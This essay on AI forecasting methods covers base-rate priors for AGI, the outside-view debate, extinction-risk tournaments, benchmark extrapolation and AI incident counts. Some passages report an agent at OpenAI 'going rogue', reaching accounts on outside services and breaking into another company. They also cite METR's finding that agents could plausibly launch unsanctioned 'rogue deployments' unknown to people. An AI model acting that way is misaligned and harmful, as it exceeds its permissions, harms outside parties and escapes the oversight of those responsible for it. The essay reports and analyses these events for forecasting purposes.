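Chance of at least one event in the next m periods = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 under different choices.

| Start of the count | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
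|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 hardly changes the answer. The forecaster has to choose the first-year chance instead, but that is easier to think about. A first-trial probability of 1/N implies an even chance of success within N − 1 trials, so the forecaster can ask how long this sort of thing usually takes. Davidson did this with several reference classes. In one made-up illustration, researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1/61. In another class, technologies that transform work as much as AGI would appear less than once a century, so the annual chance should be below 1/100. He thought all his actual arguments of this kind were fairly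 weak, and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

The same formula works for the break-in. Suppose the forecaster thinks an event like this would typically take about ten years to happen, and so sets N at 120 months. The forecast is then 7% counting from ChatGPT's release and 4% counting from 2012, compared with 21% and 7% under Laplace's rule. These forecasts are closer together, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. The ten-year guess now has more influence than the data, and a guess of two years would have given 15% and 6%.

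After combining several versions of the model, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI, and meant the figure as a starting point for people to adjust. That evidence has since become substantial. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

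### The dispute over the "outside view"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether reference classes could help with a question as large as the arrival of machine intelligence. Hanson thought they could, and chose as his class the few occasions when growth had sped up enormously, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. From these he inferred that the next jump could be very fast, but that no single group was likely to pull far ahead of the rest. He also pointed out that people who prefer the inside view can always find reasons why their case is exceptional, as investors did with internet companies in the 1990s.

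Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. A student who has handed in every essay late will probably hand in the next late. But AI could be like farming, a new kind of software or the evolution of human intelligence, and choosing among these comparisons requires a theory of what AI is. Two people with different theories will choose different comparisons, and neither can refute the other by repeating "outside view". He complained in a 2010 post that people were using the phrase to end conversations.

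Hanson and Yudkowsky both have a point. Hanson's warning about special pleading fits the evidence from construction, where planners have always had reasons why their own project would come in on budget. Yudkowsky's reply fits a 2022 forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many others saw the latest progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Skeptics also distrusted the boldest claims about AI because technologies such as the internet had done less for economic growth than forecast. These reference classes have real base rates, but they led people to dismiss the progress without examining it closely.

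In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the phrase "outside view" because people had started using it for reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of strange-sounding ideas, and much else. The evidence for reference class forecasting does little to show whether those other methods work. He suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method.

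Later uses support his complaint. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), about the 2022 tournament, uses "outside view" to mean deferring to experts and superforecasters when they disagree with you. Davidson uses it to mean a prior based on past technologies. The two methods can easily give different answers, because the experts may have ignored base rates.

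### How novelty can break a base rate

Novelty can make a base rate fail in four ways: there may be no past cases, the process that produced past cases may have changed, the definition of the event may have changed, or the forecast may change what people do.

When an outcome has no past cases, a forecaster can look at less serious incidents instead. Suppose METR's files had contained 40 incidents of agents misbehaving, none of which ended in a break-in at another company, and the forecaster expected 40 more in the next year. (These figures are invented.) If each incident counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 40/81, or 49%, chance of at least one such break-in that year. With a more cautious first-trial probability of 1/50, Davidson's formula gives 31%. Neither figure is precise, but both use evidence that a count of months without a break-in leaves out.

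A record of no incidents can also mean that nobody noticed them. When OpenAI reviewed its models' wider activity after the intrusion, it found that the models had also gained access to a few accounts on outside services during other evaluations. If any of those cases came before July, some months were counted as incident-free only because nobody had looked.

Reasoning about causes can also reveal dangers that no base rate could. By June 2026 METR had studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people knowing. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the attack matched a scenario the industry "has been forecasting".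 METR's summary gives no probability for a break-in, so we can't score it against the 7% or the 21%.

Forecasters can correct for a change in the underlying process if they can measure it. Davidson considered the objection that failures should be counted from about 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate work since then. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting there cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. A year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year does now, so he also tried weighting each year by its economic growth. The seven thousand years before 1956 then counted as only 220 trials, and the chance rose to 2.7%. When he started in 1956 and measured trials by growth in research effort instead of calendar years, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. Measuring them by growth in computing power raised it to 15%.

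For agents, the equivalent is to count exposure, such as hours of unsupervised work, rather than months. If agents did as much unsupervised work in the next year as in all the previous 43 months, m would equal n and Laplace's rule would give almost 50%. This still assumes that each hour of work is as risky as before. A more capable model or a better-guarded test environment would change the risk per hour, and the forecaster might have no data on the size of the change.

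Changed definitions are the easiest problem to fix if someone has kept the original records. The forecaster writes down what counts as the event and applies the same wording to the old cases. Skipping this step can cause larger errors than any choice of formula. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Someone who compared one year's figure for the first with another year's figure for the second would see a shift of decades even if researchers' expectations about AI had not changed. Counts of AI incidents can also jump when a database changes which incidents it accepts.

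The hardest problem to fix is that a forecast can change people's behavior. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chipmakers adopted it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Safety warnings tend to make the predicted outcome less likely. If METR's report had led OpenAI to secure its test environment in June and no break-in had followed, a forecast that gave a break-in a high probability would have scored badly despite being useful.

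One response is to make two conditional forecasts of the chance of a break-in, one if companies keep their present safeguards and another if they adopt particular new ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions like these because they show decision-makers what their choices might affect. But only one condition comes true, so nobody can check the other forecast. After the intrusion, OpenAI imposed strict controls on its research systems, so the following months will provide evidence only about agents under those controls.

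### Extinction risk

Human extinction from AI has several of these problems at once, and Laplace's rule is useless for predicting it. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years. The rule gives a 0.02% chance of extinction in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 if we count all of those years, but 83% if we count only the 14 years since 2012, the only ones with modern AI. We also could not have observed a different record, since nobody would be around to record an extinction.

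Forecasters who rely on judgment have not agreed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which McCluskey took part. The 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters, made forecasts, debated them in teams and could win money for persuading one another. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and Astral Codex Ten gives the medians for AI.

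| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Months of discussion changed few minds. The experts and superforecasters were much closer on questions with historical precedents. Based on records of past centuries, the chance of a major natural pandemic by 2100 was about 20%. Allowing for better medicine, the experts estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%, a twofold gap, compared with roughly eightfold for extinction caused by AI. Disagreement about when AGI would arrive explains only part of the gap on AI. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose only to 1%.

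There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement long concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did.

The wording of the question may matter even more. A reader of the announcement pointed out that in a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities, but the institute had not tested that.

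Nobody can yet use forecasters' short-term accuracy to choose between the groups or to argue that long-run risk is high or low. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-run risk. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly and a noisy measure pulls any correlation towards zero.

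Waiting won't show which estimate is better either. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who said 0.4% will have given survival a 99.6% probability, and one who said 3% will have given it 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would be only very weak evidence for the lower estimate.

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a reference class, like an insurer's record of car accidents, or a well-tested theory, like the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. They argue that extinction from AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a contested guess.

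One reply, which Alexander makes in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), is that people often make useful forecasts of unique events. Every election and war is unique in some respects, yet superforecasters as a group do well on such questions. This shows that a probability for a one-off event can be meaningful, but not that anyone's probability of extinction is accurate, since superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions.

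Another reply is that a government has to act as if the risk had a particular size, even if it refuses to name a number. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and that extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%, so the experts and the superforecasters should both support it. If extinction were only 1,000 times as bad as the cost, the threshold would be 1%, and the groups would disagree. Both ratios are invented, and many people would put them far higher. This reasoning helps with cheap measures, but decisions about expensive ones depend on a risk estimate that nobody knows how to check.

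Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about AGI forecasts in general. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND's report recommends using AI forecasts in the same way, to identify scenarios that deserve a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. The remaining dispute is mainly about restrictions, such as a halt to AI development, that would be justified only if the risk were high.

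## Extrapolating AI capabilities: how rules, experts and company leaders scored

The most direct comparison of statistical rules and human forecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts between June and October 2022. The 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

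In its review of those 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with the no-change rule and with trend extrapolation. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not clearly beat extrapolation. Most participants were more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

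The mix of questions helped the rules. Many were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% scores slightly worse than the no-change rule's 0%, even if 5% was a sensible estimate. The same small loss recurs on every such question.

On the AI questions, by contrast, a lot changed. AI systems did much better than most participants expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025 they also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

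| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute's summary compares people with rules only across all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how the rules did on the AI questions alone. The no-change rule can't have done well, since it puts the chance of Olympiad gold at 0% and predicts that benchmark scores will stay at their 2022 level. But most of the human forecasters did little better. On Olympiad gold, the rule's Brier score is 1.00, the superforecasters' is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. The score for extrapolation would depend on the type of curve the forecaster fitted.

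The table is only weak evidence that the experts understood AI much better than the superforecasters, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. That would give about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If we instead count the four as a single outcome and use the average probability in each column, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

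### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI progress over the year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. The table's starting value is also the no-change forecast.

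| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
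| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but lost on public concern, which hardly changed. The rule had tied with or beaten the tournament's participants, but it did badly here, largely because AI Digest had asked about things that were changing fast.

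The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly through luck. Midway through the survey period, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically about 30% below the eventual result, and later ones were about 10% above it. These errors roughly cancelled out in the combined median.

The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Its starting value was out of date, but the forecast would still have been too low with the corrected value of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure, compared with 70% to 87% for the other measures.

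The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, a topic closer to safety. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, while the no-change rule scored 1. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

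The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions like these to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined it in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

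Todd had expected more progress than most of the panel, but his forecasts for two benchmarks were still far too low. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that date. Most of the panel also underestimated METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. They expected a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April.

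The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters didn't underestimate the pace of change in every area. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

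*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.

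A forecaster can use a pace like this to lengthen a timetable. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves the period to late 2027 through mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move the period to August 2027 through December 2028. By October, Todd was citing a range of 70% to 90%.

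The 65% figure is less solid than it looks because it depends on the choice of average. Lifland and Kokotajlo got it by averaging over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions from the same data, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. That choice matters at least as much as the July revision. For METR's time horizon, they found progress at 104% of the predicted pace using a trajectory from their model, and 66% using the one they had originally published, which contained an error.

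### Straight lines in scores and in log-odds

To extrapolate a benchmark, a forecaster has to decide what grows at a steady rate. A straight line through the scores themselves, the obvious choice, eventually goes above 100%, which is impossible. If the best model got 10% of the answers right last year and 20% this year, the line adds ten percentage points every year. It therefore also assumes that getting from 50% to 60% takes as long as getting from 1% to 11%.

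The usual alternative is a straight line in log-odds. For a score p, the odds are p / (1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A straight line in log-odds means the odds grow by the same factor each year. In this example they go from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25. To extrapolate, we multiply the odds by 2.25 for each further year, then convert them back into a score by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

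| | Line in raw scores | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 10% |
| This year | 20% | 20% |
| Next year | 30% | 36% |
| In two years | 40% | 56% |
| In three years | 50% | 74% |
| In four years | 60% | 86% |

Todd blames some of his early misses on thinking in raw scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Low scores that seem barely to move can therefore be a sign of much larger gains to come.

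There is a theoretical reason for using log-odds too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is large when the questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the equation gives:

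ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

If the best models' capability rises by a steady g units a year, the log-odds of their score on any benchmark rise in a straight line, by α × g a year. The line is steeper on benchmarks with a larger α.

Forecasters sometimes need to adjust for guessing and for faulty questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, so the forecaster should first convert a score of 40% to (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%. Faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%. When Epoch reviewed the 2025 survey, all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of the problems between them, while the median forecast for the best single model had been 88%.

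FrontierMath scores show how the two methods compare on real data and how fragile both are. At the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%. A forecaster extrapolating the previous year's growth to September 2026 would have measured that growth from a late 2024 score of either 2% or 24%, depending on whether they counted o3.

| Score used for late 2024 | Line in raw scores | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
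| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. The log-odds forecast was closer both times, but including o3 made a bigger difference than the choice of method. The 24% score for o3 was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch's best result for o3 was 18.7%, which would make the log-odds forecast 61%. A forecaster with only two data points should try several plausible starting scores and give a range that covers the resulting forecasts. With more data, fitting a line through all the record scores reduces the effect of any single release.

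### When the trend changes

Even a trend line of the right shape will predict too little progress if progress speeds up. The Epoch Capabilities Index scores models on a single scale, using the method in Ho and colleagues' paper. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

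The evidence for a speed-up is good, but its size and date are uncertain. Only 17 models set a new record over the four years. Epoch's 90% range for the size is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would fall back to its old rate. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. The table shows the forecasts each choice would have produced for the index, using scores Epoch AI has published since. Each forecast starts from the best score on the date in the heading and predicts the best score on June 9, 2026.

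| Rule | Forecast from June 20, 2024 | Forecast from March 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 130 | 143 |
| Old trend, 8.3 points a year | 146 | 153 |
| Halfway, 11.9 points a year | 153 | 158 |
| Faster trend, 15.5 points a year | 160 | 162 |
| Actual score | 162 | 162 |

A forecaster in June 2024 who extrapolated the old trend would have missed by 16 points, which is about a year's progress at the new rate but only half the no-change rule's error. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the models since GPT-4 would have done worse, predicting 136, because the record had risen by less than 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024, or 3 points a year.

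By March 2025, starting the old trend from the latest record was enough to reduce its error to about 9 points. The faster trend was almost exactly right, but its rate comes from data up to December 2025, which nobody had in March. The end date also makes it look slightly more accurate. No model beat the June 2026 record for about seven weeks, and by early August the faster trend would have been about 2 points too high.

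Ho and colleagues ran their own backtest by fitting a line to the data available in September 2024 and comparing its forecast with the next year's progress. The line would have slightly underestimated that progress, even though they deliberately chose a difficult date for it, just as reasoning models appeared. The test covers only one year, though, and if the line's slope is wrong, the forecast error grows with every year.

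Forecasters who switch to a new trend as soon as one seems to appear risk reacting to false alarms. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations where the rate hadn't changed. If a forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a real doubling, then the chance after an alarm is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Weighting the two trends by their chances gives 11.2 points a year, so Todd's halfway forecasts were a reasonable response to what he knew. Todd had corrected for both the trend and the log curve by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

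Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more thorough backtest. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of AI capability, scored each curve's forecasts for the following months, then added another data point and repeated this. On three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish exactly how fast progress is now. On the fourth measure, a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. That measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

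The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much, so a forecaster would need separate evidence before applying the faster trend to, say, the quality of a model's legal advice.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that the size of a point on Epoch's index depends on the assumptions in the model behind it, much as with IQ points. People also design benchmarks with current models in mind. The speed-up appears in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, but both could have the same measurement flaw. Revenue is some evidence against a shared flaw, since it doesn't depend on benchmarks and also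 grew faster than people expected, although companies can sell more without better models. The objection hardly matters for forecasting the index itself, but it matters a good deal for inferring from the index when models will become dangerous.

### Inside knowledge or a lean toward fast progress

If company leaders forecast AI better than superforecasters, one explanation is that they know more. They see models before release and know how much computing power they have ordered. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a METR report that the website Globaia summarizes, illustrates how such access can change an estimate. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Its figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, which an outsider extrapolating from public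 scores could not have done.

The other explanation is that company leaders expect fast progress on everything, and recent progress was fast. Someone with the same expectation and no inside information would have scored well too. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases where progress was slow, or where it was fast in some areas but not in others.

In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to rapid progress in AI, and they were also more optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. If experts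 tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, this would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which is consistent with the two groups' equal accuracy overall.

The 2025 survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Expecting faster progress than other well-informed people didn't help that year, although it would have helped against the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

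Older results show that the direction of the error depends on the question and the period. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, analyzed an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, AI's economic impact. A separate survey asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. A forecaster who responds to the latest results by predicting faster progress on every AI question may therefore be correcting for a bias that doesn't apply to some of them.

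How accurate company leaders look depends heavily on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By August 2026, five had reached their deadlines and only one, Olympiad gold, had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

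Much of the disagreement with Todd comes from the scoring. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was. He says that someone who expected leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is a simple rule that multiplies a leader's stated delay by one to three. But Todd derived it from the same 18 months he tested it on, and famous predictions are a biased sample because people repeat the bold ones.

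Leaders also influence the results they predict. They decide how much to spend on computing power and which skills to train for. Epoch notes that many companies tune their models for SWE-bench Verified. A leader who says that scores on a benchmark will rise may be announcing a plan. That inside knowledge helps anyone forecasting the benchmark, but a correct prediction of this kind is weak evidence of the leader's judgment on matters the company doesn't control, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill.

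The evidence on benchmarks is better explained by a general expectation of fast progress than by special insight. Todd had no access to unreleased models, and he says he fixed his forecasts with two corrections that anyone could have made from public data. Extending the faster rate in a straight line, on the right scale, would have matched or beaten most of the people in these studies. The evidence is thin because nobody has asked company leaders for probabilities on a fixed list of questions and later scored their answers. Nearly all the results also come from one period of progress driven by one kind of model, so the expectation of fast progress has effectively passed only one test.

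A fairer test would be to have leaders predict which benchmarks will rise quickly and which will stall. A general expectation of fast or slow progress wouldn't help with that, and someone with real knowledge should beat a trend line on both. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and won't distinguish real knowledge from a general expectation. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favor people who know more about AI, but also people who simply expect it to move fast.

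## Forecasting how many AI incidents will be recorded

Most published counts of AI incidents come from two databases, and both rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a news story, and human editors decide whether it qualifies and whether it describes a new incident or one already listed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other one, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software finds news stories in many languages and sorts them into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it could plausibly do so. In September 2026, for example, it classed a story about AI's potential use in espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard because the story reported no harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*,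 point out that definitions of an incident differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database includes them, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm.

The two databases also record very different totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 in 2024. It also shows that the OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, with a record 435 in January. At that average, the monitor would record almost 11 times as many incidents in a year as the AI Incident Database did in 2025. In mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, and by mid-November the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1828. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents in 2026" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the database.

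### A growth rule

The AI Incident Database's count rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, a factor of 1.56. If the count grew by the same factor again, 2025 would have about 364 incidents. The *AI Index* reported 362 for that year. The table compares this rule with two others and applies all three to 2026.

| Rule | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 233 | 362 |
| Same increase as last year | 317 | 491 |
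| Same growth factor as last year | 364 | 562 |
| Reported | 362 | |

This test covers only one year and was done after the 2025 total was known. The match is also less close than it looks, because the database's editors keep adding incidents from past years. Of the 148 new entries listed in the May to July edition of *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which one of the editors publishes every three months, 41 describe events in 2025 and four describe events in 2024. Adding these to the *AI Index* figures raises the 2025 total to at least 403, which means the growth rule's forecast was about 10% too low. It also raises the rule's forecast for 2026 from 562 to 685.

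There had also been a year longer to add incidents to the 2023 total of 149 than to the 2024 total of 233, which makes growth between those years look smaller than it would in a like-for-like comparison. A forecaster therefore needs to specify both the database and the date of the count. The question "What total will the next *AI Index* give for 2026?" has a clear answer, and 562 is the better of the two forecasts for it, because the 233 and the 362 were both counted fairly soon after the years they cover.

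The pace of new entries gives an early hint about 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton's next list had 108. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026. After the 148 for May to July, the database added about 210 entries in the next three and a half months, or 60 a month, compared with 34 a month a year earlier. This fits growth much better than the no-change rule.

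But entries can also increase because an editor has searched harder for incidents. The May to July list has about 15 entries on Kosovo because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A team that modeled the database in 2025 noted that one person had compiled half of its reports. The insider who could help most with this forecast may therefore be an editor who knows next year's research plans, rather than someone at an AI company.

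The record is so short that any range around 562 is a guess. The largest of the three yearly errors in the backtest described below was 19%. An error of that size in either direction would put the 2026 figure between about 450 and 700.

### A Poisson regression

The team that counted the reports had built its model at a hackathon (a short competition to build something) organized by Apart Research, an AI safety group. It used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, the model for the yearly total is:

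ln(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

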